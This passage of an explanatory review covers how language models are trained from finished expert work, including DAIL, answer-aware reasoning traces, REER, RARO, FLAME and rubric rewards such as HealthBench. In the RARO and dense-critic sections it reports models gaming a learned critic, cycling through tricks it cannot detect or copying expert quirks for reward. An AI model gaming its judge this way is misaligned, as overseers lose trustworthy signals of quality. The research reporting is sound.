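Researchers have proposed two main causes. The first is that people skip steps that a human reader can fill in. Suppose the doctor writes, "He falls often, so I would hold off for now." A colleague knows why falls matter for someone on a blood thinner, but a model trained on the sentence learns to go straight from the falls to the decision. Some of these gaps come from the expert blind spot, but many are deliberate, because readers dislike having the obvious spelled out.

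The other proposed cause is that the model assigns low probability to human prose, so much of what fine-tuning changes is the model's style. This may also disrupt ways of reasoning that the model had already learned. If the wording were closer to what the model would have written anyway, fine-tuning could mostly adjust the reasoning.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this second idea directly in *Shape of Thought*. At the start of training, human solutions to contest problems had a loss of 0.86 per token, compared with 0.57 for solutions by a larger model. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. A small Google model scored 17% after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on the larger model's.

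They then had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases raised the small model's score from 17% to 20% and a nine-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%, the larger of these two models' best result with any data they tried. The paraphrases should still skip the same steps, so this is the best evidence that wording matters by itself. However, the paraphrases were only about 3% less surprising to the small model, as measured by perplexity, so improbable wording may not explain the whole gain.

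Familiar wording isn't enough either. The non-reasoning model in Du's experiment came from the same family as the base model, yet thousands of its solutions had far less effect than 20 QwQ traces. QwQ's traces worked just as well when their answers were wrong (21.2% with 50 such traces), and removing stock phrases such as "but wait" hardly changed the score (18.7%). Du and colleagues think the effect comes from the traces' underlying structure, but they haven't isolated it. Sound steps do matter to some extent. In the experiments by Chandra and colleagues, traces that merely ended in a wrong answer beat the human solutions, but a set made entirely of deliberately flawed reasoning cut the small model's score to 8%.

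Fine-tuning can do more damage to models that already reason well. *Weasel* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on traces from another source can make it perform worse than before. Leaving the reasoning out of the training data can also do harm. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), models fine-tuned on chemistry answers without traces got more questions right but rapidly stopped producing valid reasoning. A firm that fine-tuned a reasoning model on its finished memos might not notice such a loss until it gave the model an unfamiliar problem.

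### How DAIL rewrites a solution

Mendes and colleagues developed Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) to address both causes. The model rewrites the expert's solution in its own words, and a training objective then discourages it from learning the shortcuts it took while rewriting.

To rewrite an expert's solution, a frozen copy of the model gets both the problem and the solution. It is told to solve the problem as if for the first time, show every step and never mention the expert's solution. The rewritten solutions are about four times as long as the originals. In one geometry problem, the expert treats an angle as acute without proving it, and the rewritten solution adds the proof.

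Reasoning models needed a different procedure because they kept referring to the solution despite the instructions and corrected themselves less than usual. In this procedure, the model proposes each token without seeing the solution. The token stays if the copy that has the solution gives it a probability of at least 0.8; otherwise, the copy replaces it with its own. Mendes and colleagues cut these traces off after 256 tokens, so the reasoning models learned from the opening of each argument, where the approach becomes clear, rather than from a complete proof.

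The rewriting creates a new problem. A model that knows the next result can assert it with a flimsy justification instead of deriving it. To discourage this, DAIL uses another frozen copy, which gets only a list of numbers and expressions from the solution, plus the final answer if there is one. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{T}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{NR}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

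where $M_\theta$ is the model in training, which sees only the problem, $M_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the copy with the full solution and $M_{\mathrm{NR}}$ is the copy with only the results. Each of them gives probabilities for the token at position $t$, given the rewritten trace so far. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The first term therefore pulls the model towards the copy with the full solution, and the second pushes it away from the copy that jumps.

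Suppose the trace could continue either by announcing that $n = 12$ or by factoring an equation. The copy with the full solution gives each option a probability of 50%, while the copy with only the results gives the announcement 90%. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value that Mendes and colleagues used, the objective is lowest when the model gives the announcement 44%. Without the second term it would be 50%, so the correction is small, but it applies at every token.

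### What DAIL improved

Mendes and colleagues mainly report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. They made $n = 128$ attempts at each problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For a problem that the model solves in 2 of 128 attempts, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@64 is about 75% and pass@128 is 100%.

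They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 contest problems with checkable answers, using solutions from a community wiki. The results on three sets of contest problems were:

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

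Fine-tuning directly on the same human solutions made the model worse, so the rewriting and the new objective helped. But the model got better only at producing at least one right answer in many attempts, not at being right the first time. In mathematics, a verifier can pick out the one good attempt in 128, but a law firm would need someone to read all 128 memos to find the good one.

The 669 olympiad proofs are closer to work that no program can check. Mendes and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on them, and the models then matched their earlier pass@128 with roughly half as many tokens. The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, gained nothing from the 417 problems, perhaps because a model has to follow a solution before it can expand it.

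An appendix covers four tasks outside mathematics, three of which have answers that a program can check. On those three, DAIL raised pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.6% in small mazes, from 5.0% to 10.5% in a puzzle about rot spreading through a grid of oranges, and from 57.7% to 58.6% in calling software tools. Reinforcement learning with a verifier did better on the first attempt in all three, though DAIL did better over 128 attempts. In the two puzzles, the "expert solution" was a list of moves or grids, so these results provide little evidence about learning from human reasoning.

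The remaining task was HealthBench, a set of health questions that a judge model grades with rubrics. After training on 1,529 examples, the model's overall score on the harder questions stayed at 0.16. Its scores rose for communication (0.59 to 0.63) and taking account of context (0.00 to 0.09), but fell for following instructions (0.63 to 0.57). The copy that guided the training was also given the grading rubric, so the small gains may not come from the expert's answer. The appendix therefore supports transfer to other checkable tasks, but doesn't show that DAIL can teach medical judgement.

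### The cost of knowing the answer

DAIL depends on a model that writes its reasoning while seeing the solution. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues showed in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* how harmful a simpler version of this can be. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems twice, once normally and once with the correct answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reached it. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

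The copy that learned from the answer-aware traces scored 78.9% on a standard mathematics test, and the other copy scored 95.1%. On harder AIME problems the scores were 44.4% and 71.7%, while on the easiest problems there was no gap. A filter for correct answers can't distinguish the two sets of traces, because every trace in both was correct.

The answer-aware traces often stated the answer near the beginning and then argued towards it. The model learned to do the same on new problems, where it had no answer to start from. It also wrote longer traces and more often failed to finish. Lee and colleagues took the traces that stated the answer early and deleted only the line where it first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical trace. This recovered 83% of the performance lost by training on those traces.

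Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. The loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3 when the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive everything first. With more neutral instructions, the loss was about one point.

DAIL's instructions to show every step and take no shortcuts are much like the "derive first" prompt, so its rewriting step may already avoid most of the damage. The contrastive term is meant to reduce the rest by pushing the model away from a copy that has the results but not the reasons. There is little direct evidence that this term helps, though. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems, pass@128 was 41% before training, 44% with the first term alone and 46% with both, so the contrastive term added two problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions did worse than either version of DAIL, raising scores on the training problems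 but lowering them on new ones.

Lee and colleagues recommend the simplest remedy, hiding the answer, but DAIL can't do this because it trains on problems the model fails to solve unaided. In their experiment closest to DAIL, they added answer-aware traces only for failed problems, and scores still fell by 4.0 points. In mathematics they showed the model only the final answer, and a full solution might do less harm because it gives the model real reasons to follow. But in programming they did show it a full reference solution, and training on the resulting traces still lowered scores by about 9 points on two tests, although a program doesn't include the reasoning behind it, as an expert's written solution can. DAIL's second step is therefore a plausible partial remedy, but nobody has yet shown that it removes the harm.

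Other work leaves it unclear whether the solution helps. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied related methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. A Qwen3 model averaged 65.0% on three contests after training with the right solution, 65.3% with no solution and 65.1% with the solution to a different problem. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), seeing the solution reliably helped only the smallest of three model sizes choose a better way to continue after a mistake. The largest model already recovered about 80% of the time, so it had little to gain. DAIL trains on much harder problems, where a solution should be more useful, and Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test DAIL or any other contrastive method.

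Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice questions, which need little derivation. It's hard to know whether a clinical decision is more like these questions or a mathematics problem. Deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner is formally a choice between two options, but a good doctor has to work out how the factors combine.

### A physician's 70 words

Medical reasoning written to reach a known diagnosis shows a similar pattern. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a diagnosis benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission. They showed a model each patient's recorded diagnoses, asked it for reasoning that led to those diagnoses, and fine-tuned a smaller model on that reasoning.

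They then compared the smaller model's reasoning with a physician's for a woman with asthma and chronic lung disease. The physician used 70 words and favoured a flare-up of her lung disease because she was breathing fast, her oxygen was falling and her blood pressure was above its usual level. But her heart tracing had changed in a way that suggested poor blood flow to the heart, and the physician wanted a blood test for heart damage next.

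The model reached the same main diagnosis in about 200 words. It went through her medicines, vital signs, chest X-ray and blood gases, and explained how the findings fitted a flare-up. It mentioned no competing diagnosis, doubt or further test. Although the model hadn't been given this patient's diagnosis, its explanation read like a justification of a known answer, as we would expect from Lee's results. This is only one case, and Li and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

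A clinician reviewed 1,000 of the rationales and found 76% acceptable but fewer than a third fully sound. A common fault was naming a long-standing illness as the reason for the visit, such as a patient's cirrhosis instead of the acute confusion it had caused. Li and colleagues warn against using the rationales to teach reasoning. Models trained on the diagnoses alone did slightly better than models trained with the rationales at four billion parameters (0.446 against 0.434 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken diagnoses) and much better at two billion (0.434 against 0.287). Because a model wrote the rationales, the comparison doesn't show whether physicians' own reasoning would have helped.

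The physician's 70 words would be hard to train on directly, because they don't explain why each finding matters. A method like DAIL could add those explanations. But a model trained to reach the recorded diagnosis could easily drop the worry about the heart, since hospital records usually leave out possibilities that doctors considered and rejected. Such worries are useful. On six dangerous conditions, including heart attack and sepsis, a physician working from the same kind of records caught 78% of cases and the fine-tuned model caught 54%, although the physician also raised more false alarms.

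## Can the missing reasoning be reconstructed from finished expert work?

A language model can write reasoning that fits a finished piece of expert work, and training on such reasoning seems to help in some cases. Nobody has shown that the model's reasoning resembles what the expert was thinking.

Reconstructing expert reasoning is attractive because finished work is plentiful. Courts publish opinions, magazines publish essays and hospitals keep vast numbers of case notes, but hardly anyone records the thinking behind them. Interviews like Zou and Xu's can capture some of that thinking, but only slowly. If a computer could recover it from the text alone, a developer could collect 20,000 samples without interviewing any experts.

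### Searching for a plan that fits the text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start with a request and a good response to it, such as a story prompt and a popular story. Their method, REER, searches for a plan that makes the story as predictable as possible to a language model. It measures predictability by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\right)$$

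Here $x$ is the request, $z$ is the plan and $y$ is the finished text, which has $N$ tokens. The model assigns each token a probability $p$ based on the request, the plan and the text so far. If every token had a probability of 100%, the perplexity would be 1. If every token had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

A model with 32 billion parameters reads the request and the finished text, and writes a first plan. A search then refines the plan one segment at a time. The model proposes more detailed versions of each segment, and a program tries each version in the plan, recalculates the perplexity of the finished text, and keeps the version that gives the lowest perplexity. The original segment is always among the candidates, so perplexity can't rise. The search ends when perplexity reaches a target or after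 a set number of rounds.

For example, the doctor's note about the man who falls recommends stopping the ibuprofen and reconsidering the blood thinner in six weeks. A first plan might include "weigh the risks and suggest a next step". Changing this to "the falls worry me, so maybe deal with the ibuprofen first and delay the drug" would make the note much easier to predict, so the search would keep the change.

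Wang and colleagues produced 20,000 plans for about 16,000 requests. They took stories from a Reddit writing forum, using upvotes as a sign of quality. They also used passages from classic books, with requests written to fit by GPT-4o, and existing training sets, including one of ChatGPT conversations. The "experts" were therefore a mix of great novelists, popular amateurs and language models. The paper reports that literature and the arts account for 48% of the examples and law for 2.4%.

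They added reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science, for a total of 37,000 examples, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter base model on them. The result, DeepWriter, did well against older commercial models on three writing tests. WritingBench covers six fields, including law, finance and literature, and the last column averages them:

| Model | LongBench-Write (very long texts) | HelloBench (creative part) | WritingBench |
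|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepWriter | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepWriter, first plans only, no search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter without the 20,000 new examples | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |

Claude 3.7 gave the scores on LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o gave those on HelloBench. Each model also scored its own outputs. The last three rows are more informative because they compare versions of the same model. On WritingBench, the first plans and their texts added about 5 points, and the search added about 4. On very long texts, the search produced nearly all of the gain.

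However, the version in the last row wasn't trained on the 20,000 finished texts either, so some of DeepWriter's advantage may come from training on stories and essays rather than from the plans. Wang and colleagues don't report training another copy on the same requests and texts without the plans, which would be needed to test this. *R2-Write* (2026), which reuses their dataset, still describes the value of this kind of reasoning for open-ended writing as largely unexplored.

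### Learning to pass for the expert

RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), uses experts' answers without trying to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. A single language model plays two roles. As the answerer, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer and the expert's, unlabeled, and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie.

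On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, nothing for choosing the wrong one and 0.55 for declaring a tie. It therefore does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The answerer earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Reinforcement learning improves both roles together, so the answerer has to produce better imitations as the critic gets better at spotting them. The critic never sees the answerer's reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to a convincing answer earns the reward, whether or not an expert would think that way.

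This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a given reward. The inferred reward should make the expert's behaviour close to the best choice. Cai and colleagues use this method because directly maximising the probability of the expert's answer is impractical for a model that reasons before answering. Calculating that probability would require summing over the countless reasoning traces that could lead to the answer.

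They avoid this sum by learning a reward $r(a,q)$ for giving answer $a$ to question $q$. If training rewards the model but penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer whose reward is higher by $\beta$ becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it was before. To make the expert's answers probable under this formula, training has to raise the reward for expert answers and lower it for the model's own. A critic that learns to tell the two apart does just that.

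The learned reward may not be the expert's real motive. If a doctor withholds blood thinners from unsteady patients, a reward for avoiding bleeds would explain the decision, but so would a reward for avoiding complaints. The two rewards would lead to different decisions only in cases where the cautious choice is more likely to bring a complaint.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, from which they used only the final answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a request to match each one. GPT-5 also judged the results, scoring each new poem and comparing it with the published one. The Countdown results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the others for one with seven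 billion:

| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry score (0–100) | Preferred to published poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, with reasoning the model made up for them | 12.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
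| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

RARO did better than every other method that had no verifier, and on Countdown it came close to the method that had one. The poetry result is the most relevant to expert work, but GPT-5 preferred the published poem three times out of four, and no human readers judged the poems.

RARO produced ordinary reasoning for poems. When asked for a poem about a child's fragmented memory of a father leaving, the model planned to "focus on sensory details that might linger in a child's memory", then wrote about the sound of a suitcase rolling along a hallway carpet. The plan is sensible but mostly restates the request, and nothing suggests that a poet would have begun this way.

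This kind of critic can also reward the wrong things. *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the formula for an ideal critic that evaluates one piece of text at a time. The critic's output depends only on how much more likely the expert is than the model to write that text. If doctors habitually write "pt" for "patient" and the model doesn't, the abbreviation counts as evidence of expertise, and the model can gain reward by copying it.

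Cai and colleagues saw the answerer cycle through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, so they trained the critic partly on old answers. Without those old answers, a small model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. On poetry, the rewards still swung up and down during training. The critic's preferences also changed over time, and Cai and colleagues couldn't reduce them to a stable list of criteria that a person could inspect.

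The critic can also pick the best of several attempts. On DeepMath, a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8% to 68.4%. But when the same model wrote poems, the tournament did not change its 25.0% win rate against published ones, so the critic may be much less useful where there is no right answer.

Fanconi's team developed a variant that scores every token of a reasoning trace. If their critic assigns a probability $D$ that a token came from an expert, the reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which is zero at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. This "dense" reward can show where an argument goes wrong. When the team planted single errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, one model's reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time.

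Fanconi and colleagues report that their approach beat fine-tuning on the same demonstrations in seven of nine settings, but that scoring every token made training less stable than giving fewer scores. One model got 85.8% of school mathematics problems right after training with the sparsest scores, and 38.4% after training with the densest. The method needs the experts' reasoning as well as their answers, so it can't work from finished opinions or reports alone.

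In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one kind of inverse reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for each token. They extracted this reward and used it to train the models further, which made them better at following instructions.

### Forty rationales and 3,000 imitations

*Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and Ward, 2024) introduces FLAME, a system that starts from a small number of written examples and infers facts missing from people's records. Li, Shi and Ward applied it to an Illinois programme that offers people convicted of minor offences rehabilitation instead of jail. One task was to infer whether a client's risk level was moderate, high or very high.

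Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025) describes the starting material as 40 examples of a case manager's "deductions or decisions". The case manager's role is less clear in the paper. The researchers wrote a general rule based on human input, an established risk formula and the programme's own codebook, then wrote rationales for 40 clients that followed it. For example, the rule adds one point for unstable work, one for leaving school before twelfth grade and 0.3 for being male. Several of its steps end with "adjust score if needed".

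Li, Shi and Ward then gave a language model the details of more clients, each client's true risk score and one of the 40 rationales to imitate. This produced 3,000 synthetic rationales for real clients. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on these rationales, identified the right risk level about 75% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for a model prompted without fine-tuning and 45% to 60% for traditional statistical models, according to Chicago Booth Review's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*.

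Accuracy did improve, but this doesn't show that the model learned a case manager's judgement. The correct answers were the risk levels in the programme's records, and the researchers had used the codebook's explanation of how to calculate them. They also didn't fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the risk levels alone, which would have shown whether the rationales helped.

The method also gives a model several opportunities to invent things. Suppose a client's true score is 8 but the rule's points add up to only 5. A model that has to reach 8 must find three more points, perhaps by describing the client as isolated. In the paper's hypothetical example, a client who is single, has a drug problem and lives in a high-crime area "lacks positive social support", but a real client with those details might have a supportive sister living next door.

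Li, Shi and Ward did test one source of made-up details by asking GPT-4 to describe 50 zip codes from memory. It gave false information about 17 of them, such as a median household income of $200,000 for Cicero, Indiana, where the true figure was $72,280. They therefore gave the model public data about each area. They also searched the rationales for racial terms and found none, and the predicted risk levels had a similar racial distribution to the true ones. But a word search can't detect unfairness that works through neighbourhood, which is one of the rule's factors.

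An inferred fact can improve predictions even if nobody knows whether it is true. In a second study, FLAME estimated how much support hospital patients would have after discharge, which their records didn't state. With this estimate added, one statistical model predicted where patients went next with 75.6% accuracy, up from 64.8%. The researchers didn't check whether the patients had that support. The estimate may have helped because it summarized other details in the record.

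### Does a plan that fits resemble the expert's thinking?

REER assumes that a plan is good if it makes the expert's text probable. "Good" here could mean that the plan resembles the expert's thinking, or only that it teaches a model something useful.

There are good reasons to doubt that the reconstructed reasoning resembles the expert's. Suppose a search compares two plans for the doctor's note. One summarizes the note's reasons in textbook form, and the other faithfully records the doctor's thoughts, including the chair and the change of mind, which the note leaves out. A model might give the note's tokens a typical probability of 50% after the textbook plan and 40% after the faithful one. The perplexities would be 2.0 and 2.5, so the search would keep the textbook plan and discard the faithful one.

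These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Experts consider options they reject and notice things they never write down, and including either in a plan can make the finished text harder to predict. The plan that gives the lowest perplexity would be a copy of the text. Wang's team told the model not to copy, but the search still favours plans that reveal what the text will say.

The instructions also determined much of what the plans look like. The model had to profile the reader, choose a structure (one suggestion was a marketing formula) and regularly write phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Its thoughts were also supposed to make the text feel like their "inevitable product". The model had just read the finished text, so these pauses didn't reflect real uncertainty about how it would end. The plans therefore resemble the answer-aware traces that made models worse at mathematics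 in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

The claim that such plans are useful has better support, but the evidence is mixed. DeepWriter's scores fell when Wang's team left out the search, so training on plans that fit the text better did seem to help more. Removing the instruction to write "Hmm" and "Wait" also lowered the literature score from 70.6 to 62.0, while the law and politics scores hardly changed. Perhaps the pretended second thoughts made the plans for stories more varied.

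Cai's experiments suggest the opposite. Unlike Wang's, they compared a model trained on poems alone with one trained on the same poems plus made-up reasoning. Adding the reasoning lowered the poetry score from 65.4 to 57.7. Rewarding reasoning for making the published poem more probable, which is essentially REER's criterion, was barely better than no training. But the models in those experiments were much smaller than the one that wrote Wang's plans, and the made-up reasoning was produced without search. Perhaps only a strong model with detailed instructions can write plans worth learning from, or DeepWriter may have learned mainly from the stories.

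To test for resemblance, researchers could record doctors thinking aloud as they decide real or simulated cases, then have them write their usual notes. A model would reconstruct the reasoning from the notes alone, and the researchers would check whether it recovered considerations that appear only in the recordings. As a control, they could compare the same recordings with reconstructions from a different doctor's note on the same case. If those matched just as well, the reconstructions would reflect only how doctors in general think. People also leave things out when they think aloud, so the researchers should also change details of the case and check whether the reconstruction predicts the doctor's decision. For example, a good reconstruction should predict that this doctor would have prescribed the drug if the man had stood up easily.

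Testing whether reconstructed reasoning is useful requires a different experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same notes, giving each copy either no reasoning, reconstructed reasoning, reconstructions from other notes, or the doctors' recorded thoughts. Doctors would then grade the copies' decisions on new patients without knowing which copy made each decision. If the reconstructions helped only when paired with the right notes, their content would matter as well as their style. If they helped as much as the recorded thoughts but failed the resemblance test, a model could learn good judgement from reasoning that no expert had.

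## Can experts write grading criteria instead of reasoning?

Experts can write grading criteria, and in one medical experiment, training on such criteria worked much better than training on experts' answers. A list of criteria with points attached records what an expert looks for in an answer, but much less of how the expert weighs one thing against another.

A rubric works roughly like an answer key. Once the doctor writes one for the man who falls, a judge model can use it to grade 16,000 answers about him. Writing a rubric also avoids some of the trouble with explaining a decision, because the doctor can describe a good answer without remembering how they reached one.

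### From a checklist to a reward

The expert lists the criteria and gives each a weight. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights of those that the response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a request $x$ as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

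where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale.

The verifier used in mathematics is a special case of this formula. If the rubric has one criterion, "the final answer is 113", with a weight of 1, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

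For the man who falls, the doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Compares his risk of a stroke with his risk of a serious bleed | 5 |
| Asks which of the two he fears more | 4 |
| Refers him for help with his balance | 3 |
| Starts the blood thinner but lets him keep taking ibuprofen | −4 |

The last line is a penalty for a dangerous error. *MDIA* (2026) explains that OpenAI's medical tests account for penalties by dividing the points earned by the positive points available. Here, the positive points add up to 12.

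Suppose one response compares the two risks and refers the man for help with his balance, but starts the drug without stopping the ibuprofen. It earns 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points, for a score of 4/12, or 33%. Another compares the risks, asks what he fears and avoids the ibuprofen error, but omits the balance referral. It scores 9/12, or 75%.

Gunjal's team instead phrases errors positively, so a response earns the 4 points by avoiding the mistake. The total is then 16, and the two responses score 8/16 and 13/16. This change doesn't affect DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to every score or rescaling them all leaves each attempt's advantage over the others unchanged.

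If the model makes four attempts that earn 4, 5, 9 and 12 points, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 3.2. The advantages are about −1.1, −0.8, +0.5 and +1.4. Training therefore makes the last two attempts more likely and the first two less likely. Over thousands of cases, the model should learn to do what earns points, such as asking patients about their fears.

But because these advantages are relative, training can still make a dangerous response more likely. If the other three attempts had earned only 0, 1 and 3 points, the one with the ibuprofen error would have had the highest score of the four and an advantage of +1.3.

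*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling some criteria as essential. A response that fails any of them gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the rest. If the doctor made avoiding the ibuprofen error essential, the dangerous response would get zero.

A strict rule that gives no credit to any answer containing a dangerous error can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model avoids the error in only 10% of its attempts, the chance that eight attempts all fail is $0.9^8$, or 43%. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* to argue for partial credit. Developers therefore have to choose between ruling out dangerous answers completely and rewarding small improvements in a model that still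 produces them.

### HealthBench and its successor

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that models generated most of the conversations. GPT-4.1 grades responses against the criteria.

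To check the judge model, OpenAI also had physicians mark a sample of responses. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), OpenAI's analysis found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and with GPT-4.1 at rates in the same range. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, a score that weights the "met" and "not met" categories equally and has a maximum of 1.

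Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' marks. Each case consisted of one response and one criterion, usually marked by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The marks cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations, so they don't show how well physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

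The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so the disagreement did not come from a few harsh graders. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding details to a case might therefore improve agreement, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

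HealthBench no longer separates current models well. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. The team excluded it from their index but kept its successor, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI selected the newer test's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubrics, according to the summary of *HealthBench Professional*.

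In November 2026, *InclusionMed* reported these scores out of 100, corrected for the length of the response:

| Model | Clinical decision-making | Treatment planning | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 51.5 | 36.4 | 78.3 |
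| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 61.4 |
| Median of ten leading models | 55.5 | 53.0 | 48.8 | 69.1 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. They also did better at assessment and diagnosis than at planning treatment, which includes decisions like the one about the blood thinner.

*MDIA* reports that physicians' own answers scored 43.7 on the whole test, less than half the points, even though other doctors designed it. One likely reason is that rubrics reward thoroughness, while a busy doctor writes a short answer that a colleague would find adequate.

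The models' lead probably isn't only a product of the rubrics, though. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers. The panel rated GPT‑5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy. OpenAI was testing its own product, but this comparison did not rely on a judge model to add up points.

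### What training on rubrics achieves

HealthBench was designed to test models, but Gunjal's team used rubrics to train them. They took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, with seven or eight criteria on average. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with the small GPT-4o-mini as judge. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same judge, which scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

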